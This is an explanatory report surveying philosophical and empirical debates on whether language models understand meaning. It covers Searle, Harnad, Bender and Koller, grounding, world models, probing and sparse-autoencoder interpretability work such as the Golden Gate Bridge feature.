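# Whether language models understand, and whether they could examine and correct their own understanding

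## What does it mean to say that a language model understands?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write their replies by repeatedly using these probabilities to pick the next piece. They can translate, write software and solve mathematical problems, but researchers disagree about whether they grasp meaning when they do this. The disagreement is partly about facts about the systems and partly about the word "understand". Philosophers, psychologists and engineers use the word in different senses, so two people can accept the same measurements and still give opposite answers. A further question is whether such a system could examine and correct its own reasoning, including the standards by which it reasons.

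### From text to the next token

Before text reaches the network, a separate program cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, often without regard to meaning. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, received "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". The older GPT-3 received 940 as one token and 941 as two, which helps to explain why models of that period made mistakes in long sums.

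The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation. The layers include attention, which weighs how much each earlier token matters at the current point, so that the network can connect "it" with a noun several sentences back. At the end, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

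Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary holds only three words. The network scores "mat" at 2, "floor" at 1 and "roof" at 0. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The program then samples a word by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. It writes "mat" if the number is below 0.665, "floor" if it lies between 0.665 and 0.910, and "roof" otherwise. It adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the calculation. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different replies. Each round adds one token, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds.

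Training makes the scores good. The network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, start at random. At each step, a training program takes a passage from a huge collection of text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that comes next, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token. In the example, the error is 0.41 if the passage went on with "mat" and 2.41 if it went on with "roof". The task is harder than it sounds because, as *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) points out, the next word often depends on all of the preceding text, not just the words directly before it.

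A network with only this training continues text, with no built-in tendency to make it true or useful, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several replies to the same prompt, and a second network learns to predict their rankings. Its predictions serve as the reward for adjusting the language model. The resulting assistant tends to answer the question.

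Reasoning models, which came to prominence with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, go through another round of reinforcement learning. The reward often depends on a final answer that a program can check, as in mathematics or coding, and the model learns to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The model samples each token in the chain the same way as any other token. Each one then joins the input for all later tokens, so the model can use a partial result from line three on line thirty. The parameters don't change during a conversation, so anything the model picks up in it comes from the text in its input.

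### What the training objective leaves open

The fact that a language model predicts the next token tells us little about how it does so. It therefore doesn't settle whether the model understands anything, although some people take it to show that the model understands nothing. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example prompt "The best pet is a". An n-gram model, a type of program that is decades old, could continue it by counting how often "dog" and "cat" follow those words in its training text. Another program could take into account that the speaker mentioned a small flat and an allergy two pages earlier, and relate both facts to what different animals need. Training would reward both programs for the same thing, which is assigning a high probability to the word that actually follows.

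Millière and Buckner call the inference from "it only predicts tokens" to "it cannot understand" the Redescription Fallacy. A piano is a set of hammers that strike strings, but it can still produce harmony. The inference needs a further premise, that no system that predicts tokens could understand, and that premise needs its own evidence. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein similarly deny that sequence prediction rules out beliefs, but they leave open whether models have any. It seems right to leave the question of understanding open too, since rejecting this argument against it does not show that models understand.

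In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that the phrase "just a next-token predictor" is wrong about finished assistants, because a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but its maker added colours and moulds and refined it as a toy, so it is now a toy. They consider WD-40 still a product for displacing water, even though many people use it to lubricate hinges, because nobody reworked the formula for that use. They liken language models to Play-Doh, since developers optimise them after the first stage of training to answer questions and give advice. They also argue that token prediction cannot explain why a model trained on baseball does well on pitching records and badly on whisking eggs.

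This argument is persuasive about what assistants are for. It is much less helpful in deciding whether they understand, a question Grzankowski and colleagues set aside, because a large file of stored answers, refined for years to please its users, would also have the function of answering questions.

Even the word "next" is slightly misleading about what training rewards. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) starts from findings that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learn internal features that don't help predict the immediate next token. Part of the explanation is that later tokens also influence what the network learns to compute at earlier positions. Later calculations draw on earlier ones, so during training an error on the tenth word can change how the network handles the fifth. Finding out what a trained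 network does therefore requires examining or testing it.

### Systems, targets and two falling bodies

Examining and testing a language model only helps once it is clear what would count as understanding. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for specifying this without choosing a single definition. It treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target. The question "Do language models understand language?" is vague about both the system and the target. The target might be English syntax or the meanings of words, and a system could understand one without the other.

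Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which to specify the system. A base system is a general type, such as transformer language models as a class. A trained system is one particular model with its parameters fixed. An embedded system is a trained model with access to resources while it runs, such as the internet or a person who supplies hints. A distributed system is the whole ensemble, and the understanding need not be located in any one part of it. A reasoning model that writes its own chain of thought seems to be a trained system. If a model solves logic puzzles only when a person lays out the steps, its success is evidence about the embedded system, and perhaps about the model and person as a unit. Chen and colleagues admit that the levels blur in practice, because many products that look like one model pass queries among several.

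They describe two core accounts of the relation itself. On a model-based account, understanding consists in a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. Beckmann and Queloz defend a graded version of this account. At the lowest level, a network can have internal counterparts of concepts. At the next, it can connect these into facts about the world, and at the highest, it can have a compact procedure that unifies many facts under a principle. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use and Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its conversation are both accounts of this kind.

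Chen and colleagues compare the accounts using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of observed falls, with one entry for 1 second, one for 2 seconds and so on. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For a fall of 2 seconds, it gives 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, which affected the recorded falls, so EQUATION can be less accurate for the times in the table. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%.

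An ability-based account of understanding favours EQUATION if it counts generalisation, which is correct performance on cases unlike those already seen. If it counts only the score on this assessment, LOOK-UP understands more, and few people will be happy with that result. When asked about 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing because its table has no entry for that time. If the assessment had 100 questions and the examiner added 100 more about times missing from the table, LOOK-UP would score 83 out of 200, and EQUATION would score 152 if it kept its rate.

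A model-based account reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, and LOOK-UP does not. The conclusion would hold even if nobody ever asked about a missing time and the two programs gave identical answers.

The choice of account also changes how to interpret a test result. If performance constitutes understanding, a benchmark score measures understanding directly. On a model-based account, the score is indirect evidence about a system's internals, and may be poor evidence. Both accounts have problems. The model-based account is hard to apply because methods for reading a network's internal representations work only under limited conditions. A representation that never affects behaviour also hardly counts as understanding, since a person whose brain encodes Newton's law but who always misapplies it does not understand gravitation.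 The problem for the performance account is that answers to a finite set of questions never establish how general an ability is. EQUATION does well in a vacuum, for example, but this leaves open whether it understands falling objects in general or only falling objects in a vacuum.

Either account can add further requirements, such as one about causal history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, but sessions with a very similar stranger would have left it in exactly the same state. Anyone who thinks the program understands Alex but not the stranger is relying on history, since its internal state and behaviour would be the same in either case. In the falling-objects example, this requirement could favour either program. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they connect it to real falls, including the effects of air resistance. That might support saying it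 understands those falls, but it would be generous to say it understands gravity. The example does not specify where EQUATION came from. Chen and colleagues think its formula and success suggest that measurements shaped it too, but people who imagine different origins for the two programs will judge them differently.

The other requirement is subjective experience. Requiring it has some appeal when what is to be understood is grief or love, and it may be part of what persuades people in John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese messages from a rulebook. But the requirement doesn't readily settle the cases of LOOK-UP and EQUATION, and there is no accepted way to measure experience.

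### A table with no gaps

LOOK-UP fails on new questions because its table is incomplete. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a complete one. English has finitely many words, so there are finitely many strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour. A large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which one party's remarks are sensible, and the machine stores them. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator then types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins A, B, C and types its fourth sentence, and so on for an hour.

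Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He wrote about intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason, but the example also applies to understanding. His machine is the extreme case of mere retrieval, and it poses a problem for ability-based accounts that LOOK-UP does not. A question about 2.5 seconds reveals that LOOK-UP only retrieves answers, but no question within the hour can reveal this about Block's machine, because its table covers every question.

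An obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block himself estimated that with 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, and about 100 sentences in an hour, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents claimed to say what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. He also denied that his argument requires machines to think as people do to be intelligent, since Martians with quite different mental machinery could be intelligent. The argument rules out one kind of process, and Block conceded that he could not say much about the "richness" that the machine lacks.

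The size of Block's table matters more for actual language models than it did for his argument. Millière and Buckner put large models at 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, and even the largest models in 2026 have only a few trillion, far short of 10<sup>1500</sup>, so no language model can be Block's machine. A model could still be something like the smaller hybrid he mentioned in passing, which combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words. Millière and Buckner suggest treating unintelligent retrieval as the null hypothesis, the assumption that evidence has to overturn. They think the evidence does overturn it, though they grant that models can also reproduce long stretches of their training text.

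*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply whose subtitle calls Block's argument unsound, contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, so his case doesn't force us to examine the machine's internal process. If the reply is right, sufficiently searching tests of behaviour could settle whether a language model understands, whereas on Block's view they could at best show that it probably does.

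### Self-critical understanding

So far the target of understanding has been something outside the system, such as gravity or English, but it can also be the system's own reasoning. In this report, understanding is self-critical if the system can represent its own reasoning, detect errors in it, and revise both the answer and the standard by which it judged the answer. This definition does not come from Chen and colleagues, but their practice of specifying the system and the target is useful here because these three abilities have different targets, and a system can have some without the others.

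Suppose someone asks EQUATION how far a feather falls in 2 seconds. It gives 19.6 metres, which is far too much. A self-critical system would have some record that its answer came from a formula with no term for air resistance. It would identify the answer as wrong and give a lower one. It would also start checking its predictions against measured falls, instead of counting them as right because they agree with the formula. EQUATION does none of this, although on most accounts it understands falling bodies better than LOOK-UP does.

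Evidence for one part is weak evidence for the others. A language model can write "I assumed there was no air resistance" simply because explanations in its training text often contain such a sentence, regardless of how it calculated the answer. To show that the model represents its reasoning, an experimenter has to compare the report with the computation. To show that it detects errors, the experimenter has to test whether it can tell its wrong answers from its right ones without hints. A model that withdraws correct answers as readily as wrong ones is not detecting errors. If an answer improves, the experimenter also has to check whether the model itself corrected it, since a calculator or a user may have supplied the correction.

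The hardest part is establishing that a model has revised its standard. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so a standard it adopts in conversation exists only in the text of that conversation, unless someone stores it or retrains the model. An experimenter would have to show that the model applies the new standard to fresh cases, and that it switched because of a fault in the old standard rather than because the user seemed to want the change.

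## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Most people who read the word "bear" can connect it with an animal they have seen, if only in a picture. A model trained only on text has encountered "bear" only alongside other words, such as "forest" and "honey". Several philosophers and linguists have argued that no amount of such training can supply meaning. John Searle's argument applies to every computer program, whatever it learned from, but under the later arguments some machines could still acquire meaning.

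### The man in the room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, discussed programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who hear the story will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although that isn't in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer using stored information about restaurants, and some researchers held that the programs literally understood the stories.

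Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols in one batch with symbols in another by their shapes, and which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and what he returns "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs such a program, Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand the stories either. In his view, running a program is never enough to produce intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something.

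According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either. He added that if a program with suitable inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, a stomach might count as understanding things, since at some level of description it also processes information.

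Searle's answer about memorising the rulebook relies on a weak inference, that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him does. A part can have a property that the whole lacks, as a man's heart can weigh 300 grams when the man does not. Searle anticipated the suggestion that the man would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", but whether it knows more than that is the point in dispute. His stronger objection was that his opponents had no evidence of understanding apart from the answers themselves. Good answers are sufficient evidence on an ability-based account of understanding, but on a model-based account it matters what is in the rulebook. Searle left that open because he thought no rules would be enough.

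Searle's argument also applies to machines with senses. In response to the suggestion that a robot might understand, he imagined that some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from a robot's television camera and that some of those he hands out move its legs. He would have more symbols to match, but he still wouldn't know where they came from. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. But he thought that understanding depends on the causal powers of the physical system, and that running a program isn't enough to give a system those powers. If he is right, a computer couldn't understand just by running the right program, whether its input was text or pictures.

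### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) used the Chinese Room to ask a narrower question: how could symbols mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who interpret it? Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each unknown word is defined by other unknown words, so the search never reaches anything outside the dictionary. Harnad thought this would be difficult for someone learning Chinese as a second language, though cryptologists have done something similar with ancient languages by relying on their first language and their experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, which is closer to the position of a program that has only symbols.

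Harnad proposed a solution. A system could first form analog copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina, and use these to tell one horse from another. It could then learn which features reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. After that, it could learn many other words from text. A system with grounded words for "horse" and "stripes" can learn what a zebra is from the sentence "a zebra is a horse with stripes". On this account, only some words need a direct link to the senses.

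This doesn't obviously apply to language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI, whose programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, whereas Searle was also criticising neural networks. Harnad even expected neural networks to help connect names with the senses. But a network that receives only text has no senses to connect them with. Millière and Buckner's survey of the field, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), therefore describes such a network as in a similar predicament. It can learn which tokens tend to follow which, but it doesn't seem to connect any of them with what they stand for.

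### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that language modelling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They distinguish form, which is the text itself, from meaning, which is the relation between the text and the speaker's communicative intent. For example, a guest who says "it's cold in here" may intend the host to close a window. A system trained only on text receives the sentence but not the intent.

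They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen anything on the islands taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and begins to answer A in B's place. It may manage small talk, but A might ask how to build a coconut catapult or what to do about a bear. According to *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023), Bender and Koller thought the octopus might then give itself away, since it has only the text it learned from to deal with new situations.

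The octopus thought experiment contains a prediction about performance and a claim about meaning. The prediction is no longer a good guide to chatbots, which readily give advice about bears. Their training text includes a great deal about bears, while the octopus overheard only two people. The claim about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction. Even an octopus whose replies always passed as human would lack meaning on Bender and Koller's definition, because it would still have no access to what A and B intend.

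The argument therefore depends on how meaning is defined. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) describes it as convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all. If meaning has to involve a relation to something outside language, a translation program operates without meaning even if it interprets each sentence using a rich model of the world that it built from language alone. Someone could accept Bender and Koller's conclusion and still think that the program represents the world in detail and reasons well about it, which many people would call understanding.

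Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made a similar claim in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance, and a "stochastic parrot" is a system that joins pieces of language according to how likely they are to go together, without any reference to meaning. Much of the paper is about other risks of large models, including their environmental impact and the biases they pick up from their training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the stochastic parrot claim as the latest in a line of argument that runs from Searle through Harnad and the octopus thought experiment.

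Millière and Buckner note that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was mainly about linguistic meaning, not memorisation. People often take the phrase "stochastic parrot" to mean that models just repeat their training text, a claim that a model could refute by writing a new sentence. But a system that joins pieces of language at random can also produce new sentences, so novelty doesn't settle whether meaning is involved. A critic of the paper has to show that meaning plays some part in what the system does, and that again depends on what meaning is.

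### Meaning from the relations between words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) deny that meaning depends mainly on links to objects. They draw on conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of other concepts. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machine exists. Relations also matter a great deal for objects that do exist. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers*, a 2025 blog post, gives their example of a postage stamp, which one can hardly understand without the ideas of payment, letters and delivery. People use these relations when they write, so a system might learn them from text. The post also reports that models trained only on text recover the main geometry of colour space, which represents how similar colours are to one another.

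This reply accounts for abstract words well, but Millière and Buckner list several problems with it. One comes from Ned Block's influential defence of conceptual role semantics, in which a concept's role connects sensory inputs with behaviour. A text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. Another problem is that if every connection contributes to meaning, any new belief changes the meaning of every word. Someone who learned that post offices sell stamps online would then mean something slightly different by "letter".

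A more serious worry for language models is that a statistical association may not be a conceptual role. A model may have learned that "stamp" and "delivery" often occur together without using one idea to draw conclusions about the other. Whether it does is partly a factual question, because researchers can study how the model handles unfamiliar cases and what happens inside it.

Some researchers offer a related reply, that similarity of structure could connect a system with the world, in roughly the way that distances on a map match distances between towns. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus example has most force if only causal or informational links can make this connection. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map the lists of numbers that language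 models use for words onto those that vision models use for images, accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts from text. A researcher with both models makes that match, so it doesn't show that the language model knows what anything looks like. But it is good evidence that text contains information about how things look.

### Meaning inherited from other speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) defend a link between words and the world that doesn't require perception. Their argument uses the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of names. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something" can still refer to Feynman, although that description fits thousands of people. The name refers to him because it reached the speaker through a chain of people that goes back to Feynman himself. Language models get their words from people in such chains. If a model counts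 as part of the linguistic community, "Feynman" in its output could refer to Feynman in the same way.

But Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they learned it from, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Philosophers disagree about how to handle this condition. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch thinks a model's design can replace this intention, because developers build models to reproduce existing patterns of word use. Pepp drops the condition and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on reference. Lederman and Mahowald regard models as a cultural technology whose outputs get their meaning from the human writing they derive from.

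New names are harder to explain this way. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and then name a part of it that no earlier speaker ever referred to. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model has the intention needed to refer to something if that is the best explanation of its behaviour. Pepp suggests a more basic ability to have an object in mind, which doesn't require full beliefs and intentions.

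The causal reply, if it succeeds, shows that a model's words can refer to things, but not that the model understands them. If repetition is enough to pass on reference, a parrot that has learned to squawk "Feynman" may refer to him too, without understanding physics. Emma Borg similarly holds that a model's sentences can have content because of their links to human language, while the model lacks the original intentionality needed for conscious understanding. The causal reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that a model's outputs are meaningless. Conceptual role has more to do with understanding, since it concerns what a system does with a word, but it has more trouble explaining how the word connects with the world.

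These theories also disagree about which evidence matters. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, whether a model's words refer has little to do with its test scores and more to do with the history of the words. Experiments on how the model relates its concepts matter a great deal if Piantadosi and Hill are right. Millière and Buckner conclude that the debate depends crucially on prior commitments about what gives words their meaning. More experiments alone won't resolve it, but they can rule out some claims about what models can do.

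### What assertions can reveal

However we define meaning, we can ask how much of it a learner could in principle recover from text. Bender and Koller considered a system that reads computer code but never sees what the code does when it runs. Critics replied that code often contains clues to what it does, because programmers write tests. For example, "x = 3" may come before "assert x == 3", which checks that x has the value 3. Since programmers usually write assertions they expect to pass, a learner could use them to work out what the equals sign does.

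Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether such clues could ever be enough. In their mathematical model, every expression e has a value ⟦e | κ⟧ in a given context κ, the text on either side of it. The learner can ask an oracle, an imaginary source of perfect answers, whether two expressions have the same value in a context. The oracle returns 1 if they do and 0 if they do not, which is much more help than ordinary text gives. The learner must turn each expression into a representation. A second program, without access to the oracle, must then be able to tell from two representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value there.

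The learner can succeed if the language is "strongly transparent", which means that an expression, such as the sum "2+2", has the same value wherever it can validly appear. The learner goes through a fixed list of all possible strings, checks whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first match. There is always a match because the expression itself is in the list. The learner then represents the expression by the matching string's position. If the first string with the value four is "4", at position 5, the learner assigns 5 to "4", "2+2" and "1+3", and a different number to "2+3".

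Ordinary programming languages are not strongly transparent, since x can be 3 in one program and 7 in another. For the general case, Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages based on Python that differ only in the value of M, which can be any natural number or infinity. Programs in these languages test whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the learner has tried every n up to 1,000 and the answer was always "true". M could be 1,001 or infinite. Testing 1,001 would distinguish these, but if the answer were "true" again, M could still be 1,002 or infinite. The same problem recurs after any finite number of questions, so no single learner can succeed for the whole family.

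In the positive result, the learner finds out which expressions have the same value, but nothing connects that value with four apples, so Harnad's problem remains. The negative result rules out a method that is right for every language in the family, but not one that makes good guesses. A person who could only run the programs a finite number of times couldn't establish that M was infinite either, so the difficulty seems to come from finite evidence and not just from text. In the model, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, whereas in English "the dog" can refer to different dogs depending on who says it and where. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, although they expect it to be harder to understand than code.

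### Recovering sense from nonsense words

Language models can recover a surprising amount from text with most of its vocabulary missing. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) took English passages and replaced most or all of the content words, such as nouns and verbs, with random nonsense. They call the result "Jabberwockified", after Lewis Carroll's poem. They kept the word order, function words such as "the" and "with", and endings such as "-ed" and "-ing". The nonsense words were roughly pronounceable but were meant not to resemble existing English words. They then asked models to translate the passages into normal English.

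On its own, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could describe someone eating a bagel or buying a book. When the sentence appeared in a longer passage of similar nonsense, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair".

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated a disguised passage about American law and recovered its point, that federal law takes priority over state law. The passage illustrated this with labels on hearing aids, which the model turned into labels on cigarettes. Gemini 3 Pro recovered the same point when the word "BLANK" replaced every content word. None of the models ever recovered the hearing aids, but they might have seen the passage in training because it came from a published paper. The researchers therefore also tested the models on posts that were at most a few days old.

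Gemini 2.5 Pro translated one of them, a sports story. It turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" back into "88 receptions for 884 yards", probably helped by the numbers, which the researchers had left in place. But it named the wrong teams, and it turned "seven years of relative mediocrity" into "earlier seasons of steady growth", which is nearly the opposite. OpenAI's o3 turned a question about whether a kind of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw into one about the safety of the flavour enhancer MSG. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef that was otherwise very close to the original.

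Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas left the full results for later publication, so these illustrations don't establish how often models succeed. But the examples show that the arrangement of words can carry a lot of information about a passage's subject, at least for a system that has already learned English from an enormous amount of text.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain the results by treating language as a collection of patterns. Some are fixed idioms, while others are general templates, such as the one shared by "Lisa bought Mary a book" and "Mike showed Astrid a picture". A template limits what an unknown word can mean, and when many templates overlap, few possibilities remain. They compare this with reading a blurred word from the words around it. They think much human reasoning works similarly. For example, adults who can define an even number still often mistake 798 for an odd one. They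 think numerals, diagrams and other tools help people overcome some of these limits. They therefore see pattern matching as an ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it.

Part of the disagreement with sceptics is about what "pattern matching" means. This report uses it to mean answering by resemblance to training examples rather than by a procedure that holds for new cases. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also include abstract patterns that apply to new cases, such as sentences full of invented words. A sceptic could accept their results and still doubt that a model's patterns work on unfamiliar problems. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also say that the results are hard to reconcile with the idea of parroting. That seems right if parroting means repetition, but the original claim was about meaning, and Searle would regard these translations as exchanging one set of symbols for another.

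### Images, tools and feedback

Bender and Koller's conclusion doesn't directly apply to most current chatbots, because *Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. Developers now also train models on human feedback and on tasks with checkable answers. Many models accept images, and some can run code or search the internet.

On Harnad's account, adding images could well help, since a network could learn which visual features go with the word "horse". Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, as Millière and Buckner report, that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world. Representation depends instead on whether training has given the model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. We need the idea of a function to explain mistakes. If a frog's brain responds to flies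 and occasionally to bees, the response to a bee is an error only because its function is to detect flies.

Predicting text doesn't obviously create this kind of function. A good predictor gives "brain" a high probability after "You only use ten percent of your" because people often repeat the myth. If human raters then reward accurate answers, training favours internal states that help the model get the facts right. Mollo and Millière think this can give those states the function of representing the world, even in a model that has never processed an image. But raters can only reward what they believe to be accurate, so the same training may favour states that help the model sound convincing.

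A reward from a program that checks answers avoids that problem. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* argues that reinforcement learning grounds models through the consequences of what they do, and reports that this kind of training accounted for half of the computing used to train xAI's Grok 4. The post still accepts that models lack grounding in fundamental ways compared with people. That seems sensible, because a reward for code that passes its tests connects the model with how programs behave but does little to connect the word "bear" with bears.

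Tools can add more direct connections. A model that can run code can write its own assertion and see whether it passes, without waiting for a programmer to write one. This makes it a little like the learner with the oracle, though it can run only a finite number of tests. A model that can read a thermometer receives the number as text, but the temperature of the room caused that number without a human writer in between. Searle would say the model has only received another symbol. For anyone who thinks causal links can help to ground meaning, it matters what the model then does with the number, such as whether a reading of 45°C changes its advice about going for a run.

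## Do language models represent the world that text describes?

Two people can play chess without a board by calling out moves, because each can work out where the pieces are. A language model also receives descriptions of things it cannot observe, and it may or may not keep a record of their state. Researchers call such a record a world model, which Chen and colleagues describe as a representation that preserves the structure of what it represents. On a model-based account of understanding, an accurate world model would be strong evidence that a system understands. But finding one is difficult because a network's activity consists of thousands of unlabelled numbers.

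### Reading and editing a network's activity

As a network processes a token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from this list. To make a probe that detects mentions of bridges, a researcher runs the network on many texts, labels each text by whether it mentions a bridge, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations at one layer. She then tests it on new texts.

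The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. Suppose a layer has only two activations, the weights are 1 and −2, and the constant is 0.5. A text with activations 3 and 1 scores 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the probe outputs "yes". A text with activations 1 and 2 scores 1 − 4 + 0.5 = −2.5, so it outputs "no". On a graph with the two activations as axes, this probe separates the "yes" texts from the "no" texts with a straight line. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network and can separate them with a curve.

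A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptic's comparison with climate models. A program that simulates the weather may have no variable for jet streams, yet someone who knows what to look for can find them in the simulated winds. Few people would say that the program understands jet streams. Nonlinear probes can also work out part of the answer themselves. And if all the example texts without bridges are about cooking, a probe meant to detect bridges may detect travel writing instead.

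A probe can only find what its maker chose to look for, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It also addresses superposition, the apparent tendency of networks to store more features than they have neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to some property of the input. A network can fit them all by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. One neuron then contributes to many features, so examining neurons one by one reveals little.

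The autoencoder is a second network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations after converting them into a much longer list of numbers. Training penalises it for inaccurate copies and for using many entries at once, which encourages it to give each important feature its own entry. Researchers then look at which texts produce the highest values for an entry and try to name what those texts have in common. The name is an interpretation, and Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still dispute the method's reliability. An entry may stop matching its name on new text, or it may reflect a statistical accident.

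To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers need to intervene on it. They erase the feature, strengthen it or replace it with another by changing the activations partway through the calculation. Then they let the remaining layers run and compare the output with what it would have been. If the network uses the feature, the output should change in the particular way researchers would expect from the edit. If the output merely turns into nonsense, the experiment shows little, since damage almost anywhere in the network could do that.

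### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz use this example to explain what it takes for a feature to represent something rather than just occur alongside it.

The feature has to respond to the bridge however it is described. It responded to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in several languages, and to pictures. It also has to be specific to the bridge, since a feature for famous landmarks would respond to all of those too. Templeton and colleagues found that it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, although it sometimes responded weakly to similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco.

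A third requirement is that the feature has a causal role, affecting what the model does in a way that helps explain why it succeeds at tasks involving the bridge. Researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model normally answered that it had none, but with this change it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its towers and cables. It also kept bringing up the bridge in conversations on other subjects.

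This is good evidence that the feature controls what the model writes about. It is weaker evidence that the feature helps the model answer correctly, because ten times the maximum is far outside the feature's normal range. A more direct test would be to switch the feature off and see whether the model fails on questions about the Golden Gate Bridge but still answers questions about the Brooklyn Bridge.

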